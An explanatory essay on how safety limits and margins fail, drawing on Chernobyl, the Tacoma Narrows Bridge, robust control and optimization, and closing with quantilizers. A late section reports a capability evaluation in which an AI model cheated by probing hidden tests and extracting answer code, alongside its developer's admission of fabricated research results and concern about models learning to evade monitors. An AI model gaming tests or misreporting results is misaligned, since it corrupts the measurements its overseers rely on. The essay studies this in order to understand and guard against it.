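The fourth reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986, during a test of whether a turbine could power cooling pumps as it slowed down. One limit the operators had broken was the minimum operating reactivity margin of 15 rods. This margin is the extra reactivity the core would gain if every control and safety rod were withdrawn, expressed as a number of standard rods.

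The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) revises the account its advisory group on nuclear safety published in 1986. Soviet experts had originally put most of the blame on operators who broke rules. The 1992 report puts much more of the blame on the reactor's design and on the failure to explain to operators why the margin mattered.

The operators knew one reason for the limit, which was that some rods had to stay in the core to keep the power evenly distributed. They did not know that removing rods also made the reactor unstable. Water absorbs some neutrons and steam absorbs far fewer, so in this design extra steam could strengthen the chain reaction, producing more heat and more steam. Losing all the cooling water would have weakened the chain reaction when the fuel was fresh, but with fuel in steady use it would have added four to five times the reactivity at which power starts to grow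 too fast for any control rod to follow. The effect of steam grew stronger as rods were removed.

The margin fell during the shutdown that preceded the test. At reduced power, xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel, and operators have to withdraw rods to keep the reactor running. On April 25 the grid dispatcher delayed the shutdown until 11 p.m.

The operators probably did not know how low the margin was during the critical part of the test. A computer about 50 meters from the control console took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it from some 4,000 measurements, and the computer became unreliable that night. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, puts the margin at eight rods about a minute before the accident, based on later calculations from recorded data. In another article in the magazine, Anatoly Dyatlov, the senior engineer present, says the lowest figure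 the computer recorded was 13.2. He went to prison over the accident and had reason to stress the reactor's faults, but the IAEA's advisers also think the operators lacked the figure. They add that the operator probably knew the margin was shrinking.

The margin was not connected to the automatic protection system either. American rules would not have allowed this for a variable with a safety limit, because they require an automatic device to act before the limit is reached. The Soviet designers had in effect relied on operators to enforce a critical limit, although the operators could not see the margin's value in time and had been told only the less important reason for the limit.

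Obeying the limit would not have been enough. The advisers write that the staff believed the reactor was safe as long as the margin was at least 15, and call this "far from true". The margin was a total, so it did not show where the rods were. Rods near the edge of the core could count toward the total but do little in the first seconds of an emergency.

Inserting the control rods could briefly strengthen the chain reaction in the lower core. Most rods had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons, and when a rod was fully withdrawn, 1.25 meters of water lay beneath the graphite in the core. As the rod started down, graphite replaced that water and absorbed fewer neutrons. Full insertion took 18 seconds.

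Engineers had noticed this effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The reactor's chief designer told other plants and promised changes but made none, and nobody imposed the planned restriction on fully withdrawing control rods. People apparently thought the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise.

When the operators at Chernobyl triggered the emergency shutdown, most of the rods were far out of the core. The IAEA's advisers think the shutdown "may well have been the decisive contributory factor" in the explosion. They do not claim to know exactly what started it, and say a pump failure or a burst fuel channel could have set off much the same accident. Whatever the trigger, the operators had taken the reactor outside the conditions in which the emergency shutdown worked as intended. The American rule for unlisted situations would also have led them to trigger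 that shutdown.

The Chernobyl reactor was running at about 200 megawatts of thermal power, and the 1986 account said that continuous operation below 700 megawatts was forbidden. The 1992 revision found no such prohibition in the design, regulations or operating instructions, but concluded that there should have been one. The operators had also blocked the emergency core cooling system for about 11 hours, with the chief engineer's permission. The revision judged that this did not affect the accident, but criticized it as a sign of a poor safety culture.

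The accident led the NRC to re-examine American practice. The NRC's *Task CH1 Administrative Controls and Operational Practices* describes a review of whether procedures, test approvals and rules on bypassing safety systems keep plants inside "the safe operating envelope".

American plants also have rod limits, but a Westinghouse plant's limits work in the opposite direction from Chernobyl's. They restrict how far the rods may be inserted at power, so that enough of them remain raised and ready to drop. Withdrawing the rods helped make Chernobyl unstable, but it allows a Westinghouse reactor to shut down quickly. An operator who moved from one design to the other knowing the limit but not the reason for it could easily move the rods the wrong way.

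## When a limit covers mechanisms nobody has modeled

A reactor's high-pressure trip works whatever made the pressure rise. The leakage limit at Davis-Besse was just as simple, and it did nothing to stop acid from eating through the vessel head. A limit on one coarse variable protects against unmodeled mechanisms if four conditions hold:

- Every route to the harm passes through the limited variable.
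- Damage grows with that variable, and there is no cliff edge inside the margin.
- Somebody or something can measure the variable in time to act on it.
- The system has a safe state and can reach it from the point where it crosses the limit.

A limit can protect against unmodeled mechanisms only if it restricts the quantities that lead to failure, operators can measure those quantities in time, and the response to reaching the limit is safe. Flight 587 broke up below its maneuvering speed because the load on its fin depended on sideslip, which had no limit. At Chernobyl, the computer calculated the reactivity margin too slowly, and the emergency shutdown was itself dangerous. Even experienced engineers can believe that one of these conditions holds when it does not, as happened with the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

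### A bridge designed for 120 miles an hour

In 1938 Washington State's engineers planned a bridge over the Tacoma Narrows with a stiffening truss 25 feet deep, at an estimated cost of $11 million. Leon Moisseiff, a consultant from New York, replaced the truss with a solid girder 8 feet deep, and the bridge cost $6.4 million. He relied on deflection theory, in which the weight of a long bridge's deck and cables supplies most of the stiffness it needs. According to *1940 Narrows Bridge*, a history by the state's transportation department, the theory treated wind only as a force that could push the bridge sideways.

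Three engineers who reviewed Moisseiff's design acknowledged that its ratio of main span to width, 72 to 1, was unprecedented. But they wrote in their report that this "should give no concern" (quoted in Griggs, 2022, *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*). They thought the only limit on narrowness was how far the deck could move sideways in the wind before drivers felt uncomfortable or afraid.

The deck began bouncing in the wind during construction. After the bridge opened, a newspaper reported that Clark Eldridge, the state engineer who had drawn up the original plan, considered a four-foot bounce harmless. The designers had allowed the center span to rise and fall 10 feet or more as the temperature changed, so he thought the design covered the strain "with a large factor of safety". His reasoning would have been sound for slow movement, but the deck was moving many times a minute.

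On November 7, 1940, four months after the Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened, the wind reached 42 miles an hour. *Tacoma Narrows Bridges*, a page by the American Society of Civil Engineers, calls the storm "rather moderate". At first the deck rose and fell 38 times a minute. At about 10 a.m. it began to twist, 12 times a minute and up to 45 degrees each way. Just over an hour later most of the main span fell into the water.

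Engineers designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge for winds of 120 miles an hour, according to *Revisiting the Galloping Gertie* (Cheruku 2018), an article in STRUCTURE magazine. The bridge collapsed in a wind of 42 miles an hour. The steady push of the wind increases with the square of its speed, so it was about 12 percent of the design value. A federal board reported on the collapse in March 1941, in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff 1941). The board concluded that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers usually considered, including wind (reprinted in Griggs 2022). It blamed the bridge's extreme flexibility and its small capacity to absorb dynamic forces.

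The static wind load was therefore the wrong variable to limit. The deck's own motion caused the harm, and even the most conservative limit on the sideways force would not have bounded that motion.

### How the wind drove the twisting

In *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, Green and Unruh favor explanations of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse in which the deck's movement produced the forces that kept it moving. Physics textbooks often describe the collapse as resonance, in which the wind pushes in time with the bridge's natural frequency, but Green and Unruh point out that the frequencies don't match. A 42-mile-an-hour wind would have shed vortices (swirls of air) from the deck about once a second, while the deck twisted about once every five seconds.

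One such model, by Allan Larsen, begins with a deck that is already twisting slightly. Each time the deck passes through level, a vortex forms at its upwind edge, above the deck if that edge is rising and below it if the edge is falling. The vortex drifts across the deck at about a quarter of the wind's speed, and its low pressure pulls the deck toward it. In a slow wind, the vortices take energy out of the twisting. At a critical wind speed, each vortex crosses the deck in exactly one twisting cycle and adds as much energy as it removes. In any faster wind, the vortices add more energy than they remove.

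The critical speed in this model is 3.6 to 4.0 times the deck's width divided by the time one twist takes. For a 39-foot deck twisting 12 to 14 times a minute, this gives about 19 to 25 miles an hour. Green and Unruh note that wind tunnel tests found a similar threshold, although the model does not correctly reproduce the deck's behavior in much faster winds.

Crossing this threshold even slightly has a large effect. Suppose that just below it each twist is 3 percent smaller than the last, and just above it each is 3 percent larger. After 100 twists, which take about eight minutes, a twist of 1 degree has either shrunk to a twentieth of a degree or grown to 19 degrees. At this rate, a deck that could survive 1.5 times as much twisting would last only about 14 more twists, or just over a minute. The real deck twisted for about an hour, so the growth must have leveled off, but extra strength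 would still have given little protection.

The wind had passed the critical speed given by Larsen's formula hours before the twisting began. The federal board thought that a band holding the deck to the north cable at mid-span had slipped. Until it slipped, the band may have kept the deck from twisting freely. *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015) reports that researchers still disagree about the trigger. Whatever the trigger was, the wind speed hardly changed when the twisting started, so an engineer watching only the wind would have had no warning.

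*On the variation of longitudinal and torsional frequencies* (2016) cites an older result that common bridges also have a threshold wind speed above which they flutter. WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine* gives 100 miles an hour as a typical speed for this kind of flutter. Tacoma's low stiffness had lowered its threshold from the far end of the design range to well inside it.

### A limit that might have worked

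The designers could not limit the wind, but they could have limited the bridge's slenderness. WSDOT compares the bridge with three others of the period.

| Bridge | Girder depth to main span | Width to main span |
|---|---|---|
| George Washington | 1:120 | 1:33 |
| Golden Gate | 1:168 | 1:47 |
| Bronx-Whitestone | 1:209 | 1:31 |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1:350 | 1:72 |

A designer who stayed within the proportions of existing bridges would have built a deeper and wider deck, even without knowing about flutter. Engineers who have studied Eldridge's original plan, which had a 25-foot truss, think that bridge would still be standing.

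Slenderness would have been a better variable than static load because any wind-driven oscillation has to overcome the deck's stiffness and damping, and a slender deck is usually less stiff. But slenderness is still a rough guide, since the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge also bounced despite being much less slender, and even a wide, deep deck can have a shape that makes it prone to oscillate in wind.

Designers had given up this protection because deflection theory made the deep truss look unnecessary. Wind had wrecked or seriously damaged ten suspension bridges between 1818 and 1889, and builders had responded with stiffer and heavier decks. By the 1930s designers attributed these failures to heavy traffic and poor workmanship. So the profession had encountered flutter before, but had forgotten it and did not model it.

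### Time to act and a safe state

Professor Burt Farquharson of the University of Washington had been testing a model of the bridge in a wind tunnel for months. He recommended fitting curved shields to the girders to smooth the airflow, and the bridge authority approved the idea in early November, days before the collapse. He could measure the deck's response to wind, but the results came too late to use.

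How much time is enough depends on how fast the danger grows. Automatic emergency braking, for example, has very little time. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, define its safety envelope as a set *S* of states from which the car can stay safe, and require braking from any state in *S* to lead only to states in *S*. They note that it must react much faster than people can.

Suppose a car travels at 30 meters per second (67 miles an hour) toward a stationary obstacle, and its brakes slow it by 7 meters per second every second. It needs 64 meters to stop. A system that takes 0.3 seconds to react adds 9 meters, so its limit is a gap of 73 meters. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 109 meters, so she will hit the obstacle if the car enforces the 73-meter limit by warning her.

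The 73-meter limit works whether the obstacle is a stalled truck or a fallen tree, so it covers obstacles nobody has listed. But it holds only if the brakes work as well as expected. If ice cut the deceleration to 2 meters per second squared, the car would still be traveling at about 25 meters per second when it reached the obstacle.

A stopped car is also in a safe state only if the traffic behind it can stop. Rueß and Burton note that braking at the wrong moment can cause severe harm. On the day of the Tacoma collapse, officials closed the bridge shortly after 10 a.m., and the three people caught on it crawled to safety. The closure put drivers in a safe state but did not protect the bridge, because the wind was still acting on it.

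### Limits on mass and energy

A limit on the amount of something dangerous can cover every route to an accident without any theory of how accidents happen. Suppose a laboratory of 200 cubic meters keeps one 50-liter cylinder of nitrogen at 200 times atmospheric pressure. Nitrogen is dangerous because it displaces oxygen, and the cylinder holds about 10 cubic meters of it, measured at room pressure. If all of it escaped and mixed with the air, the oxygen would fall from about 21 percent to 20, roughly the effect of climbing 1,400 feet. The drop would be the same whether a valve leaked, a hose split or somebody opened the cylinder on purpose.

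This limit is strong because mass is conserved, but it bounds only the total amount of gas. In a 10-cubic-meter storeroom, the same leak could lower the oxygen below 8 percent, which can kill within minutes. The judgment that the laboratory is safe rests partly on the assumption that the gas spreads out. Nuclear inventory limits have a similar weakness when they depend on what fraction of the material an accident would release.

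The limit also covers only one harm. The compressed gas in the cylinder stores roughly 2 megajoules, about as much as a 1.5-tonne car moving at more than 110 miles an hour. If the valve snaps off, the escaping gas can launch the cylinder across the room. Even a laboratory that keeps very little nitrogen needs a chain or a protective cap to guard against this.

Energy is also conserved, so a machine can release at most the energy it stores plus what flows in. At Tacoma, almost all the energy came from the wind. The wind striking the main span's girder carried about 8 megawatts, and the deck needed to absorb only a small part of that over repeated twists. Limiting stored energy therefore bounds what a battery can release once it is disconnected from its charger, but does little for a structure in a steady wind.

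Some dangerous things are not conserved. Limiting a laboratory to a milligram of live virus doesn't bound the harm from an escape the way a one-milligram limit on poison does, because the virus reproduces in its hosts. Software and data have the same problem, since anyone who obtains one copy can make more.

### Whether the routes have to be known first

A skeptic could call the condition about routes circular. To know that every route to a harm passes through the limited variable, an engineer would seem to need a list of the routes, and she could then model those routes directly.

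The engineers who reviewed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge design can fairly be criticized for their confidence, which came from a theory of wind loading that left out the mechanism that destroyed the bridge. But some limits don't depend on knowing the mechanism. A cylinder cannot release more nitrogen than it contains, however it leaks. Similarly, at low enough speeds a wing stalls before lift can overload it, whatever made the pilot pull back on the controls.

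Barriers give a weaker form of the same protection. Radioactive material inside a containment building can reach the public only through the wall or an opening in it. Engineers can find the pipes, hatches and cable passages by inspecting the building, which is much easier than listing every accident that could happen inside. They still have to know what could break the wall. The accident that releases radioactive material may also raise the pressure on the wall, and corrosion can weaken a barrier, as it did to the reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse.

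The objection therefore applies to some limits much more than others. An engineer who relies on a conserved quantity needs to know what can enter, leave or multiply. If she relies on a barrier, she needs to know its openings and what can weaken it. If she has neither, the limit depends entirely on her understanding of the mechanisms, so it is hardly more reliable than her model of them.

### Sound abstraction

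Computer scientists have a precise name for a coarse model that leaves nothing out. A sound abstraction is a simplified model that permits everything the real system can do, and usually more. Dalrymple and colleagues define it using four things: the real system's dynamics *f*, its simplified dynamics *g*, a set of simplified states, and a relation *a* that links each real state to the simplified states that describe it. The model is sound if

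*f* followed by *a* ⪯ *a* followed by *g*

The left side takes a step of the real system, then describes the result in simplified terms. The right side describes the starting point in those terms, then takes a step of the simplified model. The symbol ⪯ means, roughly, that the right side must allow everything the left side produces. If this holds for every step, it holds for any number of steps, so the real system can't reach any disaster that the simplified model can't reach.

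For example, a water tank might overflow at 10 meters. Its inlet can raise the level by at most 2 meters an hour, and once an hour a device reads the level and shuts the inlet if the water is at 8 meters or more. A simplified model might have only four states:

| State | Water level | Possible states an hour later |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 6 m | Low, middle |
| Middle | 6 to 8 m | Low, middle, high |
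| High | 8 to 10 m, inlet shut | Low, middle, high |
| Overflow | Above 10 m | Not needed, since no other state leads here |

The model contains no pumps, customers or leaks, and it lets water leave the tank at any speed for any reason, yet it is enough to prove that the tank cannot overflow. The proof is correct, but the model is sound only for inflows of up to 2 meters an hour. If a storm adds 3 meters in an hour, the level can jump from 7.5 meters to 10.5, which the model does not permit.

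A model that permits everything is sound, but it can't be used to prove anything. An analyst who merged the middle and high states would no longer know whether the inlet was shut, so she would have to allow an overflow that cannot happen. Deflection theory had the opposite fault. It gave useful answers, but its model had no state in which wind twisted the deck.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe an ambitious version in which the world model is a proven abstraction of the basic laws of physics. They expect this to require an immense amount of computation. Because physical theories are accurate only in certain domains, Dalrymple and colleagues would also have the safety specification require that the system never leave those domains. The model's assumption would then become part of the operating envelope.

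### The small-gain condition

Control engineers have a theorem about unmodeled errors in feedback loops. An autopilot, for example, measures an airplane's altitude and corrects any difference from the target altitude. Engineers design such a controller using a model of the machine, but want it to remain stable on the real machine, which the model never matches exactly.

Let *P* be the model of the machine and *K* the controller. Both depend on the frequency of the signals passing through them. How strongly the loop follows a command at each frequency is its complementary sensitivity:

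*T* = *PK* ÷ (1 + *PK*)

If *T* is 1, the machine follows the command exactly. A peak of 1.25 means that at the worst frequency its response is 25 percent too large. Now suppose the real machine is *P*(1 + Δ), where Δ is the relative error in the model. The quantity that determines whether the loop is stable becomes

1 + *PK*(1 + Δ) = (1 + *PK*)(1 + *T*Δ)

Suppose a feedback loop is stable when the relative model error Δ is zero, and the error then grows gradually to its full size. The loop can become unstable only if (1 + *L*)(1 + *T*Δ) reaches zero at some frequency, where *L* is the modeled loop gain and *T* = *L*/(1 + *L*). The first factor cannot be zero because the original loop was stable. The second is zero only if *T*Δ equals −1, which cannot happen if the size of *T* times the size of Δ stays below 1 at every frequency. If the size of *T* peaks at 1.25, the loop tolerates any stable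 relative error below 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80 percent.

This result is strong because the engineer does not need to know what causes the error. If a worn valve, a weak motor and a slow sensor act together, the loop stays stable as long as their combined error is below 80 percent. Frazzoli (2011), in *Robust Stability*, calls this the "unstructured" small-gain theorem, since it uses no information about the unknown part except that it is stable and how large it can be. However, LibreTexts' *Stability Robustness Analysis* notes that the theorem does not use any special structure in the uncertainty, so engineers may reject designs that are safe.

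The error caused by a delay depends on the signal's frequency. If a signal arrives half a cycle late, the machine pushes when it should pull, and the relative error is 200 percent. A tiny delay can make a very fast signal half a cycle late, so nearly every real machine has a relative error above 80 percent at some frequency. Engineers deal with this by making *T* small at those frequencies. Where *T* is 0.1, the loop tolerates an error of up to 1,000 percent. In *Stability Robustness*, Dahleh and Verghese explain that models are commonly accurate at low frequencies and get worse at high ones, so high frequencies are usually the right place to give up performance.

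A loop can remain stable and still perform poorly. With an error of 70 percent, the example loop could magnify some disturbances up to eight times more than the model predicts, and with an error of 79 percent, up to 80 times more. An engineer who needs the machine to be accurate as well as stable must keep the error far below the theoretical limit.

The same reasoning shows that a small torque from the wind could be enough to destroy the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. The deck and the wind formed a feedback loop, because the deck's twisting changed the airflow, which in turn twisted the deck. If the deck's damping was 0.5 percent of the amount that would stop it from oscillating at all, a rhythmic torque at its natural frequency would twist it 100 times as far as the same torque applied steadily. The small-gain condition would then guarantee stability only if the extra wind torque caused by twisting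 stayed below about 1 percent of the deck's own restoring torque. Stronger steel would not change either number, but a stiffer or better-damped deck can tolerate more wind.

### Where the bound comes from

Both methods replace a list of mechanisms with a bound on their combined effect. The tank's owner needs a maximum inflow, and the control engineer needs a maximum error at each frequency. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on robust control assume that the real machine belongs to a stated set of possible machines, but an engineer who builds the machine has to justify that assumption.

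An engineer can measure the bound on a model's error by driving the machine at many frequencies and comparing its response with the model's. This can reveal errors she had not thought of, but only at the frequencies and in the conditions she tests. A narrow resonance can fall between two test frequencies, and the machine can wear out after the test. After the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, engineers began testing bridge designs in wind tunnels, and the Washington State Department of Transportation says these tests are now required for every bridge built with federal money. Such tests could in principle have caught the flutter, but engineers first had to learn that they needed to test in moving air.

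A physical limit built into the hardware can give a better bound. A motor cannot deliver more power over time than its supply provides, and water cannot enter a sealed tank faster than its pipe allows. In the tank example, rain entered without passing through the pipe, so the engineer still needs to check that water cannot get in any other way.

Past designs can also supply a bound, but only if the new design resembles them. The proportions of earlier bridges might have supplied one at Tacoma. The 1938 reviewers knew that the bridge's narrowness was unprecedented, but accepted it because they saw no reason in their theory to object.

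None of these bounds is certain, so it helps to keep checking them while the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to audit or monitor the relevant parts of a world model during operation, because its assumptions may hold only part of the time. The reactivity check in a nuclear license does this by comparing measurements with predictions. The contractors at Tacoma noticed a discrepancy when the unfinished deck moved considerably in the wind, but Moisseiff assured them it was not a problem.

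## What happens to a margin when an optimizer chooses the action

Moisseiff's shallow girder for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge looked like a bargain because deflection theory left out the twisting that destroyed the bridge. When people choose the highest-scoring of several designs, an error in the scoring can determine which one they choose.

An optimizer is a person or program that compares many options and picks the one with the best score. Moisseiff compared a few, while a computer can compare millions, including designs or actions that no engineer would have thought of trying. The argument that this weakens safety margins has three premises:

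1. Engineers size a margin for loads and designs that nobody selected for exploiting the errors in their model.
2. An optimizer picks whatever scores best according to the model.
3. An option can score well because it is good or because the model errs in its favor.

If all three are true, an optimizer tends to pick options that the model overrates, and the overrating gets worse as the optimizer compares more options. This happens even if the optimizer isn't designed to defeat the margin and has no information that the model has errors.

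Premise 1 is only roughly true, as Tacoma shows. But human designers usually compare few options, most of them similar to designs that already work, so the errors they select for are usually small. Operators can also take a damaging action without searching for one, as the first officer of Flight 587 did with the rudder.

### Ten million fittings

A program searches for the lightest version of the wing fitting, which has a limit load of 100 kN. It trims metal from each candidate until the strength model predicts failure at exactly 150 kN, so every candidate has a predicted safety factor of 1.5. The model is right on average, but its error for any one candidate has a standard deviation of 10 percent. For simplicity, this example assumes that all the candidates are actually equally strong for their weight. The program then trims the most metal from the candidate whose strength the model overestimates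 most, so that candidate is the lightest.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest overestimate among 10,000 candidates averages about 38.5 percent. The true factor is then 1.5 ÷ 1.385, or about 1.08.

| Candidates compared | Overestimate for the winner | True factor | Chance that the true factor is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 percent on average | 1.50 | 3 in 10 million |
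| 100 | 25 percent | 1.20 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 39 percent | 1.08 | 0.3 percent |
| 1 million | 49 percent | 1.01 | 25 percent |
| 10 million | 53 percent | 0.98 | 94 percent |

The winner among 10 million candidates would break at about 98 kN, below the limit load. Every row uses the same model and required factor, and only the number of candidates changes. An engineer who tested the model on random fittings would find it accurate enough, since a random fitting has almost no chance of breaking below 100 kN.

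The example overstates the effect in two ways. Ten million variants of one layout share many of their errors, so they count as far fewer independent candidates. Real candidates also differ in quality. If their true strength for their weight also varied by 10 percent, the winner among 10,000 would owe only about half of its lead to the model's errors, and its true factor would be about 1.18. If the model's error were also half as large, the factor would be about 1.38. A better model helps in two ways, because its errors are smaller and the optimizer's choice depends less on them.

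This effect is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down once governments use them for control. People now usually take the law to mean that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For the fittings, the measure is predicted strength per kilogram.

The law also covers a more dangerous case, in which the measure works well for familiar options and fails for unfamiliar ones. Deflection theory had worked for wider, deeper bridges. Engineers could not have learned from its typical error on those bridges how wrong it was for a deck as slender as Tacoma's, and the designers arrived at such a deck because they were looking for a cheaper bridge.

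### Optimized structures and small imperfections

Structural engineers met this problem before they had computers to do the searching. A thin-walled cylinder under compression can buckle suddenly, often at a load far below the theoretical value for a perfect cylinder. In his 1945 doctoral thesis, the engineer Warner Koiter explained that small dents and waves in the wall, even ones too slight to notice, can cause this early buckling.

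Bushnell (2011), in *Imperfection Sensitivity*, shows predictions from Koiter's theory for cylinders and spheres. They depend on the size of the imperfection compared with the wall thickness, δ ÷ t, and on a coefficient *b* that measures how sensitive the structure is. If *s* is the collapse load as a fraction of the perfect structure's buckling load, a common form of the relationship is

(1 − *s*)<sup>3/2</sup> = 2.6 × √|*b*| × (δ ÷ t) × *s*

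When *b* has a magnitude of 1, an imperfection of 1 percent of the wall thickness removes about 8 percent of the strength, one of 10 percent removes about 32 percent, and one of 50 percent removes about 62 percent. If the engineer applied a safety factor of 1.5 to the perfect structure's buckling load, an imperfection of one-ninth of the wall thickness would eliminate the margin. In a wall 2 millimeters thick, that imperfection is less than a quarter of a millimeter.

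Optimization can make a structure more sensitive to imperfections. In the 1970s the British engineers Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt warned about designs in which two kinds of buckling would occur at the same load. A hollow square column, for example, can bend as a whole or ripple in its walls. With a fixed amount of metal, a wider column resists bending better but has thinner walls. Making it 10 percent wider raises the load at which it bends by 21 percent and lowers the load at which its walls ripple by 32 percent. An optimizer that assumes a perfect column therefore chooses the width at which the two loads are equal, because a wider or narrower column would buckle at a lower load.

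At the width the optimizer chose, the column is predicted to bend and its walls to ripple at the same load, and each kind of buckling makes the other worse. A slightly rippled wall is less stiff, so the column bends more easily. Bending compresses the wall on the inside of the curve further, so it ripples more. A column 10 percent narrower would have had 19 percent less predicted strength, but its walls would not have rippled until nearly twice the load that bends it. The optimizer removed this gap between the two loads because the gap does not make a perfect column stronger.

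The optimized column may still be the strongest available for its weight, even with imperfections. But its real strength falls further below the prediction than that of less optimized columns, so a safety factor based on those columns does not account for the larger shortfall.

### Optimal and adaptive controllers

Control engineers found a similar weakness in a method that is provably optimal. For a machine described by linear equations, they can calculate the controller that minimizes the average squared deviation from the target plus the squared effort of the controls. If this controller, called a linear-quadratic regulator, can measure the machine's full state, it has a guaranteed stability margin. The controls can have half the expected effect, or lag by 60 degrees (a sixth of a cycle), before the machine becomes unstable.

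Usually the controller can't measure everything, so engineers add a Kalman filter, which estimates the rest from noisy measurements and a model of the machine. The combination is called the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator, and it is also optimal if the model is right. In *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978), Doyle concluded that the LQG regulator has no guaranteed margin.

He proved this with an example that has only two state variables. Let *q* be how heavily the designer penalizes deviations, and σ how strong she assumes the random disturbances to be, relative to the measurement noise. The machine becomes unstable if the real controls are stronger than the modeled ones by more than

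1 ÷ (*f* × *d*), where *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*) and *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ)

The controls can be at most 5.6 percent too strong when *q* and σ both equal 1, and at most 0.09 percent too strong when both equal 1,000. Hardly any real machine could meet the second limit. As the designer asks for tighter control, the margin shrinks toward zero, even though the regulator remains optimal for the model.

This optimizer gives up the margin because its score doesn't reward having one, not because it searches through random errors for a favorable error. Engineers soon learned to recover much of the margin on many real machines by deliberately giving the optimizer a false model, in which large disturbances enter through the controls.

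An adaptive controller changes its own settings while it runs, so it keeps optimizing after the designers have finished. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) examines what happens if the real machine has fast behavior that the model leaves out. In its best-known example, the controller treats the machine as having a simple, gradual response, and for such a machine stronger feedback is always safe. The real machine also has a fast component that barely shows when the machine moves slowly. This component makes the loop unstable if the feedback gain (the strength of the correction) exceeds about 17.

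The controller raises its feedback gain in response to an error that a higher gain should remove. A steady disturbance or vibration can leave a permanent error, so the gain keeps slowly rising. The controller may work well for a long time before the gain passes 17 and the machine starts to oscillate violently. Rohrs and colleagues traced the problem to parts of the adaptation process that can amplify some signals without bound.

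Rohrs and colleagues published the paper in a journal in 1985, with an editor's note that it had already caused years of discussion and a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues later answered it in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, proving that an adaptive controller can tolerate unmodeled dynamics if a rule keeps its settings within a fixed region. Their proof applies to linear machines whose full state the controller can measure. Such a rule is an operating envelope for the controller itself, and choosing its limits requires knowing where the danger begins. In the example, a cap of 10 on the gain would have been enough because the danger begins at 17, but it would have been too high if the danger began at 7.

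### A measurement that GPT-5.6 Sol distorted

Current AI models also exploit errors in the checks that people apply to them. METR (2026), which tests the capabilities of AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

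METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software setup. The result depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

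| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. If a company had set a limit of 40 hours for some kind of deployment, the same model would have passed or failed depending on how the results were scored. A 50 percent margin would not have covered an uncertainty that large.

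METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to the review. OpenAI has also acknowledged the behavior. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) quotes the company's documentation on "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

The measurement does not show why GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. Training that rewards a model for passing tests would also reward getting around them, which could plausibly explain the cheating, but METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can change how often a model cheats. METR used other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors. METR returned to the difficulty in a November post on newer evaluations, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities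 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehavior was so obvious, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried if future models misbehaved much less visibly, since they might have learned to avoid detection. If developers keep adjusting a model until their monitor stops finding cheating, they are selecting for whatever passes the monitor, and they may end up with a model that doesn't cheat or one whose cheating the monitor misses.

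### Quantilizers

One way to protect a margin is to optimize less, because an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will accept any harm that its score leaves out. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that optimizes less in a paper presented in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reprints her abstract, which gives the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

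Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as those a careful human trader might take. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random, weighted by its probability under the trusted distribution.

The bound on harm takes only a few steps. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution, and *c*(*a*) the harm it causes, which is zero or more. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of *q*, so it must divide each one's probability by *q* to make them add up to 1. It never picks the other actions. No action can therefore become more than 1 ÷ *q* times as likely as before, so

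expected harm ≤ (1 ÷ *q*) × Σ *p*(*a*) × *c*(*a*)

The sum on the right is the expected harm from the trusted distribution. If one trusted action in a million is disastrous and *q* is 0.001, the quantilizer causes a disaster at most once in 1,000 choices on average. The rate reaches that maximum only if every disastrous action ranks in the top thousandth.

In the fitting example, picking at random from the lightest thousandth of the candidates gives a true safety factor of about 1.12 on average. The chance of a true factor below 1 is about 0.03 percent, whether the program compares 10 million candidates or 10 billion. If the program always took the lightest candidate, that chance would approach 100 percent as the number of candidates grew. Picking at random does give a somewhat heavier fitting.

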